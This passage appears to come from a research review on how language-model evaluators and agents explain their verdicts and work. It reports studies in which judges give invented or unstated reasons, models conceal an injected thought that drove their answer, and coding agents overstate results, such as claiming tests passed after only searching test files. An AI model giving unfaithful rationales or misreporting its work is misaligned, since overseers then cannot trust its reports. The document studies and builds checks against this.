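Shao and colleagues trained a second evaluator to check whether the problems listed by the first evaluator exist and justify its score. They multiplied the first evaluator's reward by this rating, so inventing a problem lowered the reward. The average quality rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. But the second evaluator's ratings were used both to train the first evaluator and to measure its improvement, so some of the improvement may come from the first learning what the second accepts.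 *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes similar checks on evaluators' reasons in the training data for Nemotron, another model for olympiad mathematics.

Rewarding only correct verdicts may not improve an evaluator's reasons, because with only two answers to choose from, finding the real fault often isn't the easiest way to get the verdict right. Wang and colleagues trained the same model with and without a reward for its reasons. Rewarding only the verdict lowered its rationale consistency from 25.1% to 21.1%. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%, which suggests that the model often chose an answer first and then found something to praise in it.

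In the other version, Wang and colleagues multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for matching the experts' reasons. Rationale consistency rose to 37.2%, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. On JudgeBench, a collection of difficult comparisons, two models trained this way were 9.1 and 6.3 percentage points more accurate than the same models trained on verdicts alone. Most of the improvement in reasons didn't carry over to creative writing, a new kind of text, where rationale consistency rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%. Rewarding the reasons alone didn't work, because the model then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

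### R-Align

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares each rationale with a single reference instead of a list of points. Gemini 3 Pro writes the reference by combining several experts' comments or, where only the preferred answer is known, by explaining why that answer is better. A grader picks out the decisive factors in the reference and checks whether the evaluator's rationale identifies them. Lai and colleagues call the share of correct verdicts that fail this check "spurious correctness".

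In one example, a user has frozen during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and the other is clinical. The evaluator prefers the sympathetic answer and gives its bulleted list as the reason. The answer does have a bulleted list, so the reason is accurate but irrelevant to the user's situation. Spurious correctness therefore includes irrelevant reasons as well as false ones.

During training, R-Align rewards the evaluator only if the verdict is correct and the rationale passes the check. Lai and colleagues trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model this way and compared them with versions trained only on verdicts. The table gives the results on HelpSteer3, the collection of expert preferences that Wang and colleagues used.

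| Model | Training as an evaluator | Correct verdicts | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 72.9% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Verdicts only | 72.9% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% |

Training on verdicts made the larger model's reasons worse on this collection and on two others. The same training changed the smaller model's rate by at most about two points, and not always for the worse. The results are good evidence that rewarding verdicts doesn't fix bad reasons, but weaker evidence that it generally makes them worse.

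More capable models did better without this training. GPT-5 had a spurious correctness rate of 11.7% on HelpSteer3 with reasoning and 20.5% without it. But DeepSeek-V3.2's rate was higher with reasoning (29.5%) than without it (24.9%). Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, at 5.6%, but that figure is hard to trust because the same model wrote the references and graded the rationales. The grading seems reasonable, at least on the 53 cases that people checked, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.90 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses.

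### DeCert

In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue against comparing rationales with a reference, because a rationale can differ from the reference and still be sound, or resemble it while relying on invented evidence. Their method, DeCert, checks the reasons against the answers being graded, though it still needs the correct verdict.

DeCert breaks a rationale into claims and gives it three scores. For soundness, a model checks whether each claim is true of the answer it describes and whether each conclusion follows, and a conclusion scores no higher than the weakest claim behind it. For coverage, a model that hasn't seen the rationale lists up to six issues that should matter, and DeCert checks how many of them the rationale addresses. Decision support measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict. DeCert multiplies the three scores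 and takes the cube root, so high scores on two can't make up for a very low score on the third.

In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a question asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10<sup>12</sup> metres. Answer A correctly gives about 6.62 hours. Answer B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply and gets about five minutes. Two rationales conclude that A is better, but one identifies B's conversion error while the other states that "about 5 minutes" is factually correct and favours A mainly for its presentation. The first scores 0.944 for soundness and 0.981 overall, and the second scores 0.232 and 0.488. A reward based on the verdict alone would treat the two rationales as equally good.

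To turn these scores into training data, Sun and colleagues collected eight judgments of each pair of answers. If some verdicts were wrong, they trained the evaluator to prefer the best judgment with a correct verdict over the worst one. If all eight were correct, they paired the best rationale with the worst, provided the scores were far enough apart. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs came from the second case, and training on verdicts alone could not have used them.

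Small models from two families were 2.7 to 3.7 percentage points more accurate on two collections of comparisons when trained with DeCert than when trained on verdicts from the same data. Among the reasons examined, the share with a conclusion that didn't follow fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. The models' reasons also agreed somewhat more with those of human experts, although DeCert used no human reasons in training.

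Sun and colleagues also tested the scoring directly by replacing the evidence in existing rationales with invented details. The overall score fell noticeably in 89.5% of cases. It also fell in about a fifth of cases when they added only true but irrelevant details. Coverage is probably the weakest part of the method. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini, the model that lists the important issues, found only 29% of those that human annotators had identified, so a rationale may get no credit for raising an important issue missing from the list.

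In Sun and colleagues' own comparison, their Qwen3-8B evaluator gave more correct verdicts than the 8B version of R-Align, by 3.4 points on both collections. The two were trained on different data, and the comparison didn't measure whether their reasons were true. DeCert's soundness check is a more direct way to detect false claims about an artifact. R-Align's grader is instructed to fail invented reasons, but it mainly checks whether the rationale mentions the decisive point, so it might well pass a rationale that mentions that point and also adds an imaginary flaw.

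### Whether a correct verdict is enough

A false rationale may do no harm if the verdict is right and nobody reads the rationale. For example, a company that wants to send the better of two replies to a customer needs only the choice. Checking reasons also takes human experts or additional models, and in some of these experiments it improved the verdicts by only a few points.

An evaluator's reasons matter when someone acts on them. An engineer who trusted Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanation would rewrite the formula for the shock speed and leave the reversed subtraction in place. An author who hears that a citation has a content error may correct the sentence and keep citing the outdated document.

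People rarely know in advance whether an evaluator's verdict is correct, so they may use its rationale to decide whether to believe it. If the rationale is false, a reader who finds that the stated defect doesn't exist may dismiss a correct rejection. A reader who doesn't check may trust the evaluator more than it deserves and accept its next verdict too.

An evaluator's bad reasons can also be a sign that its future verdicts will be unreliable. Lai and colleagues trained copies of the same model with two evaluators, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, rewarding each copy whenever its evaluator preferred the copy's answer to a fixed alternative. The evaluators were about equally accurate on HelpSteer3 (74.1% and 74.7%), but RRM-32B had a much higher rate of spurious correctness (59.0%, against 40.0%). The model trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse on outside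 tests even though its reward kept rising.

The rationales can't have caused this directly, because the reward depended only on the verdicts. A likely explanation is that an evaluator can pick good answers by their bulleted lists as long as good answers tend to have them. Once the model in training learns to add a bulleted list to every answer, the evaluator's verdicts become unreliable.

The two evaluators differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't show that the reasons made the difference. R-Align provides a better-controlled test because Lai and colleagues changed only how they rewarded the evaluator. Models trained with R-Align evaluators averaged 59.7 and 61.7 on eight outside tests, depending on the evaluator's size, compared with 57.6 and 59.4 for models whose evaluators were trained on verdicts alone. The gain of about two points is modest, but the models received only the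 evaluators' verdicts, not their reasons.

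## Written reasoning that did not decide the verdict

Comparing a rationale with the work can show that the rationale is accurate, but not that it produced the verdict. The evaluator in the triangle example was right about the addition but approved the line because of the teacher's marks. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer, bypassing the written reasoning.

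Written reasoning can read the same whether or not it decided the verdict. In the river example from Arcuschin and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" 198 times out of 200, sensibly explaining that the river is in the northern hemisphere and the other place is not. It also answered "no" to the reverse question 126 times out of 200, often claiming that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The contradiction is visible only when the answers to both questions are compared. Across 4,834 such pairs of questions, the share with this kind of contradiction ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, both now old models. Even these contradictions don't establish the cause, because changing the order of the names may change which facts a model recalls.

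Researchers get firmer evidence by keeping the artifact the same, changing something that shouldn't matter, and checking whether the verdict or the reasons change.

### Changing the labels on two summaries

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, did this with 1,000 summaries. An evaluator saw a document and two summaries, chose the better one or declared a tie, and explained its choice in two to four sentences. In most experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content. When two people compared 100 pairs, one called 94 of them ties and the other 92, so an evaluator had little reason to prefer either summary.

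The researchers varied only the labels:

| Condition | What the evaluator sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| True | Summary 1 labelled as the work of a language model, summary 2 as the work of an older program that extracts sentences |
| Flipped | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | Credible-looking badges that carry no information |
| Revealed after | Flipped labels for the first verdict, then the true ones, with a chance to revise |

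("True" is a loose name for pairs in which a language model wrote both summaries.)

An evaluator is *cue-invariant* if the labels affect neither its verdicts nor its explanations. For verdicts, this means

Pr(*r* | *X*, *C*) = Pr(*r* | *X*),

where *r* is the verdict, *X* is the texts and *C* is the labels. Once we know the texts, learning the labels shouldn't help us predict the verdict. For explanations, the condition is

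E[*φ*(*e*) | *X*, *C*] = E[*φ*(*e*) | *X*],

where *e* is the explanation, *φ* is any property of it that we can measure, and E is the average. Suppose an evaluator praises summary 1's fluency in 20% of its explanations without labels and in 60% when the label credits a language model. It violates the second condition, even if it chooses the same summaries as before.

Tapwal and colleagues treat invariance as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. An evaluator that always picks the longer summary would be unaffected by the labels, but it could still give accuracy as the reason for every choice.

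The evaluators were five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows how often, in 1,000 comparisons, each model chose summary 1 when it had to give its verdict straight away. None declared a tie, although the instructions allowed it.

| Evaluator | Blind | True | Flipped | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
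| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Adding labels changed the verdicts, but it isn't clear that the evaluators followed the labels' content. An evaluator that favours language models should switch to summary 2 when the labels swap, yet all five still preferred summary 1 by at least three to one. The paper's main text accordingly reports almost no movement towards the flipped labels, but its appendix describes the same counts as strong anchoring to the labels. A preference for the first summary shown shouldn't explain the result either, because the researchers randomized the order. The safest reading is that the labels shifted verdicts that the texts could not justify, and that nobody has properly explained the direction of the shift.

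In the revealed-after condition, between 76% and 85% of verdicts changed once the evaluators saw the true labels. But Mistral-7B had already chosen summary 1 every time under the flipped labels, so any change moved it away from the summary the true labels favoured. These models may treat any correction as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

To find out whether the reasons moved too, Tapwal and colleagues took the pairs on which an evaluator gave the same verdict with flipped labels as without labels, and measured how far its explanation had drifted. They turned each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The drift between explanations *x* and *y* is

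*δ*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − cos(*x*, *y*)) / 2,

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. Identical explanations score 0, and embeddings that point in opposite directions score 1.

The reported drift is 0.75 to 0.81 for all five evaluators, which the researchers interpret as substantial rewriting. These values are hard to believe as average distances, because a drift of 0.75 requires a cosine similarity of −0.5, which would be extraordinary for two English explanations of the same choice. The paper also defines a second measure, the share of explanations that drifted by more than a set amount, and the reported values may be that share instead. Either way, a few extra words in a prompt can change a model's phrasing without changing its reasons.

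A second measure tests the content of each explanation by checking whether its embedding is closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other one. Mistral-7B's explanations were closer to the favoured label about 43% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B's 25% to 35%, and the other models' at most 10%. No model reached half, so this is weak evidence that the labels shaped the explanations, and their effect on the verdicts is much better established.

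### Labels that move verdicts but not reasons

If labels change an evaluator's verdicts but not its stated reasons, those reasons leave out something that affected the verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested for this more directly, with six evaluators that included larger models such as GPT-4o. Each evaluator judged 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. One text in a pair might carry a note dating it to 1950, and the other a note dating it to 2025. The researchers swapped the notes, compared how often the evaluator chose the first text before and after the swap, and counted the rationales that mentioned the dates.

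For stories, the swap changed the rate by 9 to 71 percentage points, depending on the evaluator. Claude 3 Haiku's rate changed by 71 points, so it reversed its choice on at least 71 of the 100 pairs, but it never mentioned the dates. No evaluator mentioned the dates in more than 5% of its rationales. On factual questions, GPT-4o's rate changed by 30 points, and it never mentioned the dates either.

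A preference for newer factual answers is defensible, because an explanation from 1950 may well be out of date. But an evaluator with that reason could easily state it, as Qwen3-235B did in 57% of its rationales. Dates are a worse reason for preferring one story to another, and when judging stories, even Qwen3-235B mentioned them only 5% of the time, although its choices shifted by 29 points.

When the notes described the writer of a factual answer as black or white, Qwen mentioned this in 46% of its rationales and Gemma-3-27B in 25%, but their choices barely changed. Searching rationales for signs of bias would therefore have flagged these two evaluators even though the label had little effect, while missing Claude 3 Haiku's bias where the label decided most of the verdicts. All six models are well behind current ones, and the instructions asked for a brief reason, which left little room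 for a full account.

### Fixing the evidence before the scores

Tapwal and colleagues propose a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference, which makes the evaluator commit to its evidence before it can express a preference. In the first turn, the evaluator writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the exact passages that support each note, but gives no scores or verdict. The system then locks the notes. In the second turn, the evaluator uses only the locked notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. The total scores determine the ranking, and the final justification has to refer to the notes.

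The researchers compared this with immediate verdicts and with a version where they told the evaluator to consider the same four criteria but locked nothing. The table gives the number of ties in 1,000 comparisons, from the evaluator with the fewest to the one with the most.

| Instructions | Blind | True | Flipped | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four criteria | 710–840 | 76–215 | 71–210 | 95–240 |
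| Locked evidence | 824–937 | 825–925 | 823–923 | 816–928 |

With the criteria alone, the evaluators identified most of the ties when there were no labels but few when labels were added. Mistral-7B reported 710 ties without labels and 76 with them, and chose summary 1 in 920 of the other cases. With locked evidence, the labels had little effect. Gemma-2-9B, for example, reported 937 ties without labels and 925 with them, and its other verdicts were split almost evenly. After the labels were corrected, 5% to 22% of verdicts changed with locked evidence, compared with at least 76% under the other two sets of instructions.

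These are large improvements, but a tie was nearly always the right answer. An evaluator that declared ties indiscriminately would have done just as well, so the method also needs a test on summaries that differ in quality. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of locking the evidence. In the printed instructions for the criteria version, the verdict comes before the explanation, so the benefit may come from writing down any evidence first. The labels also stay in view while the evaluator writes its notes, so it could still select evidence to suit them. Locking the evidence is more useful against influences that nobody has thought of, since anyone who knows that a label is irrelevant can remove it, but the experiment tested only influences that the researchers chose.

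### Self-checks with little effect on the answer

A model's check of its own work can have no effect on its answer. The model writes "let me verify this", redoes a calculation, and gives the answer it would have given anyway. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls a step decorative if it barely affects the answer.

They estimate a step's effect by making small changes to its numbers, adding or subtracting up to three. They then cut the reasoning off after that step, prompt the model for its final result, and see how the probability of its original answer changes. They do this twice. The first test leaves all the earlier steps intact and measures whether the step is necessary. The second also alters the numbers in the earlier steps, and measures whether the step is sufficient to lead the model back to its answer. The score is the average size of the two effects:

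score = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|).

In the example of the triangle with a perimeter of 30 cm, the model might end with the check "25 + 144 = 169, so the third side is 13". The probabilities here are invented. With everything intact, the model gives 30 a probability of 0.98. Changing the numbers in the check lowers this to 0.97, so necessity is 0.01. When the earlier steps are altered, the probability is 0.40 with the check intact and 0.10 with it changed, so sufficiency is 0.30. The score is the average of the two, 0.155. The check barely affected the answer when the earlier steps were sound, but it made the right answer much more likely when they were wrong.

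Zhao and colleagues count a step as decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% from the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. These percentages cover every kind of step, and most of the decorative steps are intermediate calculations, so the percentages do not show how often self-checks are decorative.

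Some self-checks had almost no effect on the model's confidence in its answer. Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression to cot *x*, then wrote "Check:" and correctly went through the algebra again. When researchers corrupted this check by replacing a 1 with a 4 and making the powers wrong, the model's confidence in cot *x* changed by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier steps were intact.

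They also looked at cases in which a decorative self-check was correct. After they altered the earlier steps, the model disregarded the check and gave a wrong answer. To make the model use the check, they tried a technique called steering. They took the average internal activations on highly influential steps, subtracted the average on steps with no influence, and added the difference to the model's activations as it processed the check. At the best-performing layer, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of the cases.

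The result suggests that the information in the check was available but the model failed to use it. However, some of the improvement may have come from disturbing the model in any direction. In a related test, where the researchers steered models to ignore a corrupted step, random changes of the same size corrected between 21% and 77% of the wrong answers. Steering in the intended direction did better every time, though sometimes by only a few percentage points.

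### Explanations for an injected thought

Written reasoning can also have a large effect that the model doesn't report. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three open reasoning models 50 requests for lists in which one item almost always appears, such as Albert Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into the model's chain of thought, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave that item out. The reason was either plausible (pseudoscientific groups have misused Einstein's name) or extreme (Einstein was human, and the model hates humans). They then asked the model why the item was missing.

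| Model | Item listed, no injection | Item listed, extreme reason | Item listed, plausible reason | Extreme reason disclosed | Plausible reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The thought injected into the chain of thought usually decided the answer, but when asked, the models mostly gave other reasons, such as wanting a diversity of fields. At least one of these models evidently had access to its earlier reasoning, unlike o3, which had lost its own by the time users questioned it. The model replied that its private reasoning had contained an emotionally charged instruction to avoid Einstein.

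The disclosure rates may be too low. A reply counted only if it restated the injected reason and presented it as the model's own, so vaguer admissions were excluded. The rates may also include answers that still listed the item and so had nothing to disclose. The paper describes asking the follow-up question when an item was missing, but it also reports follow-ups to all 30,000 answers with an injected thought. DeepSeek-R1 still listed the item in 43.6% of the answers with a plausible reason. If the rates include those answers, its true disclosure rate for plausible reasons could be as high as 63% instead of 35.3%. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme reasons only to about 7%, so that low rate is much harder to explain away.

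Hao and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B's activations during these explanations resembled a pattern associated with flattery, with correlations of up to 0.56. This is suggestive at most, since 0.56 is the highest value among many items and comes from one small model. An invented explanation could result from an attempt to please or from training that discourages hateful writing, and neither requires a plan to deceive.

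Evaluators that write a rationale after the verdict pose a practical problem for anyone relying on them. The rationale explains a choice already made, and these models explained their choices badly even when the real reason was available to them.

### Measures that disagree about the same reasoning

The measured rate of unfaithful reasoning depends heavily on the test. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave 12 open models multiple-choice questions with hints towards a wrong answer, and collected 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Three classifiers then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did in 74.4% of cases according to a search for set phrases, 82.6% according to the same search backed by a panel of three models, and 69.7% according to Claude Sonnet 4.

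The gap was far wider for hints that appealed to someone's opinion, where the panel method accepted 97.3% of cases and Sonnet accepted 53.9%. The models' rankings also changed between the panel method and Sonnet's verdicts, with Qwen3.5-27B falling from first to seventh and OLMo-3.1-32B rising from ninth to third.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as acknowledgment. In a typical case, a model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as acknowledgment because the reasoning mentions the hint. Sonnet does not, because the reasoning doesn't present the hint as a reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible and has no human labels to decide between them. Sonnet's reading seems more relevant to verification steps. The model had chosen another answer before it saw the hint, so "after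 careful analysis" probably misdescribes how it arrived at B, even though it mentions the professor.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to hint tests more generally. A short written account can't include everything that influenced an answer, so leaving out a hint may make the reasoning incomplete without making it unfaithful. In their own hint test on three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning counted as unfaithful. When they replaced the written reasoning in these cases with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings and 60% of the time in one, so the reasoning had mattered even though it never mentioned the hint. They also found that part of a hint's influence can pass through written reasoning that doesn't name it.

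They also generated many responses to each question. Gemma-3-4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning a professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts, which they regard as a sign of incompleteness. This is the weakest part of their case, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its responses, independently each time, would have an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts. A user normally reads only one response. More attempts also made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or marked with black squares.

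Their broader point does limit what the label experiments can establish. Claude 3 Haiku may have weighed the qualities its rationales describe, with the dates affecting how it weighed them. The rationales would then be incomplete rather than invented, but they would still mislead a reader who wanted to know whether the story or the date had decided the verdict.

### Accurate checks that change nothing

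Nemotron3-Nano's check of cot *x* was correct and written out in full, though the word "decorative" can suggest that a model only pretended to check. The check had no effect because the answer was already there and the check agreed with it. It therefore fails Barez and colleagues' test of faithfulness, but it isn't fabricated, because the model did the algebra it reported and described the result accurately.

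Redundancy can make a useful step appear to have no effect. If a chain of thought reaches a result in two ways, changing either one may do nothing because the model can rely on the other. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) addresses this objection using the share of steps that prove necessary when researchers remove them one at a time. A share of 37%, which it found for a MiniMax model, would fit about three overlapping routes to the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's 91% on school-level arithmetic problems would fit one. A share of 1% would need about a hundred routes, which is hardly plausible. This is an argument against redundancy as the full explanation for a long chain of steps that have no effect, but it is weaker for a single self-check, which is supposed to repeat earlier work. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) avoids the confusion by scoring redundant steps separately from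 unfaithful ones.

Self-checks seem to be mostly repetition. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that once a reasoning model has proposed an answer, its further reflections mainly confirm it and seldom change it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that the checks DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ made after an answer largely repeated their earlier reasoning and added little that could expose a mistake. Because a good check should leave a right answer unchanged, only wrong answers can show whether a model uses its checks.

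A written check can help a reader catch a mistake even when it doesn't affect the model's answer. In the cases that Zhao and colleagues tried to repair by steering, the model had written a correct check and then given a wrong answer. A reader who compared the two would have found the mistake without knowing anything about the model's activations.

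## Checking claims against records the model did not write

Many claims in a model's report would, if true, leave a trace outside the model's text, such as a logged command or a changed line in a file. A person or program can look for that trace and compare it with the claim, without knowing how the model produced the report.

### The procedure

1. Split the report into claims that a record could confirm or contradict. "I fixed the login page and all tests pass" contains two.
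2. For each claim, name the record that would exist if it were true, including the version and conditions it would have to cover.
3. Fetch that record from the log, the files or the tool that produced it. A quotation in the report doesn't count, because the model wrote it.
4. Mark the claim as *supported* if the record matches it and *contradicted* if the record conflicts with it. Mark it as *misattributed* if the record is real but belongs to another version, test or measurement, and as *without a record* if nothing turns up.

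It helps to specify which record should support a claim before searching for evidence, because a long log contains something that resembles almost any claim. Searches of research agents' files for reported numbers had this problem and accepted most of the unsupported numbers.

Suppose, in a constructed example, that an agent has been working on build 42 of a web service and makes five claims. (An endpoint is an address at which the service accepts requests.)

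| Claim | Record to look for | What the checker finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 tests pass | A full test run after the last edit | "48 passed" and exit code 0, after the last edit | Supported |
| I raised the time limit from 10 to 30 seconds | A changed line in the file comparison | 10 replaced by 30 | Supported |
| The service runs on Windows | A run on a Windows machine | Runs on Linux only | Without a record |
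| The typical response time is 120 milliseconds | A timing test of build 42 | 120 milliseconds, measured on build 41 | Misattributed |
| All endpoints respond | A successful reply from every endpoint | An error from the export endpoint | Contradicted |

Two of the five claims are supported, and each of the other three needs a different response. The export endpoint needs repair, while the timing test only needs repeating on the new build. The service may well run on Windows, but nobody has tried it. If the agent had written "I ran it on Windows", a complete log without such a run would contradict the claim.

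Deciding whether a record matches a claim is often the hard part. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with their session logs. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its commands had only searched the text of the test files. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to a shared repository, but it had only listed them. Both logs contain commands related to the claim, so a hasty checker might accept the reports. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) requires a record to match the claim on more than the file or tool involved. The two must also agree on whether the agent planned an action or carried it out, tried it or succeeded, read a file or modified it, and claimed a check or performed one.

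Yang and colleagues applied similar rules to 435 work reports by coding agents and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.2%). That is close to the 34.7% of sessions in which Transluce's judge found overselling in the same public collection, although the definitions differ. Yang and colleagues did not call a claim unfaithful just because it lacked a test, and they left claims unresolved when the necessary evidence was missing. Some of the unresolved claims may be false, so 37.2% may be too low.

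The researchers also built FaithDetector, an automatic checker that runs on GPT-6 Astra. It lists a report's claims, compares each with the agent's earlier actions, and quotes the evidence for its judgment. On 419 of the reports, it scored 93.1% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was given the same records and asked only whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. A structured comparison seems to help even when the model already has the evidence.

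### Ten "PASS" claims

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, rechecked ten announcements of completed repairs on AITRAP, a live platform used by 19 agents. Each announcement was a claim that a particular change to the platform's code had passed verification. The main check was whether the file named in the announcement contained the promised safeguard. Six claims passed and four failed.

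The details of the four failures make that rate less alarming. Two of the safeguards were in a different file. Another was in a file with the right name, but in a directory that the search hadn't covered. In the fourth case the relevant text was in the named file after all, and Lei and Lei could not reproduce their own verdict. The paper's summary suggests that some fixes may not exist at all, but its breakdown locates the relevant text for every one of the four. (Finding the text of a safeguard doesn't show that it works.)

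Another of their checks wrongly required the file's last modification to be no earlier than the announcement. An agent that repaired a file and then announced the repair would fail unless someone edited the file again later.

Ten claims are far too few to estimate a general failure rate. Lei and Lei describe them as every claim of this kind in about six weeks of announcements, so the 40% failure rate applies only to one platform in that period. If the ten were a random sample from a larger group, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would be 12% to 74%. The researchers also ran the platform, and one of them operated the account that made the announcements, so it isn't clear how many of the claims a model wrote. The study is more useful as a warning that a mechanical check can itself be set up to search the wrong place.

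### Programs that read the result directly

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares a program's verdicts with a model's on tasks in desktop software. Its collection has 1,000 tasks in 33 applications, including browsers, office software and drawing tools. For each application, a coding agent wrote a program that reads the application's state from sources such as saved files and internal databases. After an agent attempts a task, the program runs about seven checks on average, such as whether a spreadsheet cell holds the right value.

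The programs matched human annotators' verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for an LLM judge. The judge reviewed the agent's reasoning, actions and selected screenshots, and could request more screenshots if needed. An agent that types two entries into one cell instead of neighbouring cells can produce a screenshot that looks about right, but a program that reads the cells will find the mistake.

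The programs read the application's state, but the judge model saw only pictures of it, so this isn't an equal comparison of programs and models. A model with access to the same state might do much better.

The programs also needed a lot of debugging. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 fairly easy tasks and compared the programs' verdicts with those of a model that had examined the agent's work. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the program was wrong on 76 of them. Automatic repairs fixed 68 of the 76. On the 120 tasks with human labels, the repairs raised the programs' agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%. Before the repairs, the programs agreed with people on about 102 tasks, only seven more than the judge did, so much of their final lead over the judge came from corrections that a model had helped to find.

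Some conditions are also hard to express in code. A program can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but may be unable to check whether the arrow visibly connects them. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 such tasks from the collection, which probably makes programs look somewhat more widely useful than they are.

### Models that have to look at the evidence

For open-ended tasks on the web, a verifier may have to judge whether a user would be satisfied. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, designed the Universal Verifier for this purpose. It works in several steps:

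1. A model writes the criteria for success from the task alone, so it can't adapt them to what the agent did.
2. It scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and keeps the most relevant ones.
3. It extracts evidence from those screenshots and scores the criteria. Where a screenshot conflicts with the agent's account, the screenshot takes precedence.
4. It looks for harmful side effects, such as an unwanted item in a shopping cart.
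5. It decides separately how well the agent worked and whether the user got the intended result.

In one case, the verifier deducted a point because the agent recorded the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron", which is easy to miss in a long session.

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two earlier ones, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, on 140 sessions labelled by their own staff and 106 labelled by outside annotators. The table shows how often each verifier approved a failure or rejected a success when judging the outcome.

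| Verifier | Model | Failures approved (staff labels) | Successes rejected (staff labels) | Failures approved (outside labels) | Successes rejected (outside labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

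The paper's main comparison gives the Universal Verifier a near-zero rate of false approvals, against at least 45% for WebVoyager and 22% for WebJudge, but those two verifiers were running on older models. Switching WebVoyager to the newer model cut its false approvals from 45% to 10% on the staff's sessions, so the model explains much of WebVoyager's gap. The design still made a difference, since the Universal Verifier approved fewer failures than either rival running on the same model.

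The verifier also rejected nearly a third of the successes. That may be acceptable when a false approval would be harmful, but its rejections are weaker evidence than its approvals. The 8% is probably a better guide to new tasks than the 1%, because the developers had refined the verifier on the sessions labelled by staff.

The human labels are also uncertain. On the outside set, the verifier's agreement with people was 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of human annotators agreed with each other at between 0.53 and 0.57. When the annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed failures they had missed, but some may have deferred to the verifier.

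*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a model-based verifier that comes closer to the procedure at the start of this section. A model examines the log and the final files and proposes claims, each with a pointer to its source. Separate software then fetches the source and compares exact values mechanically. For claims that need interpretation, it gives another model only the claim and the cited passage. The verifier can approve a criterion only on the basis of claims that pass this check.

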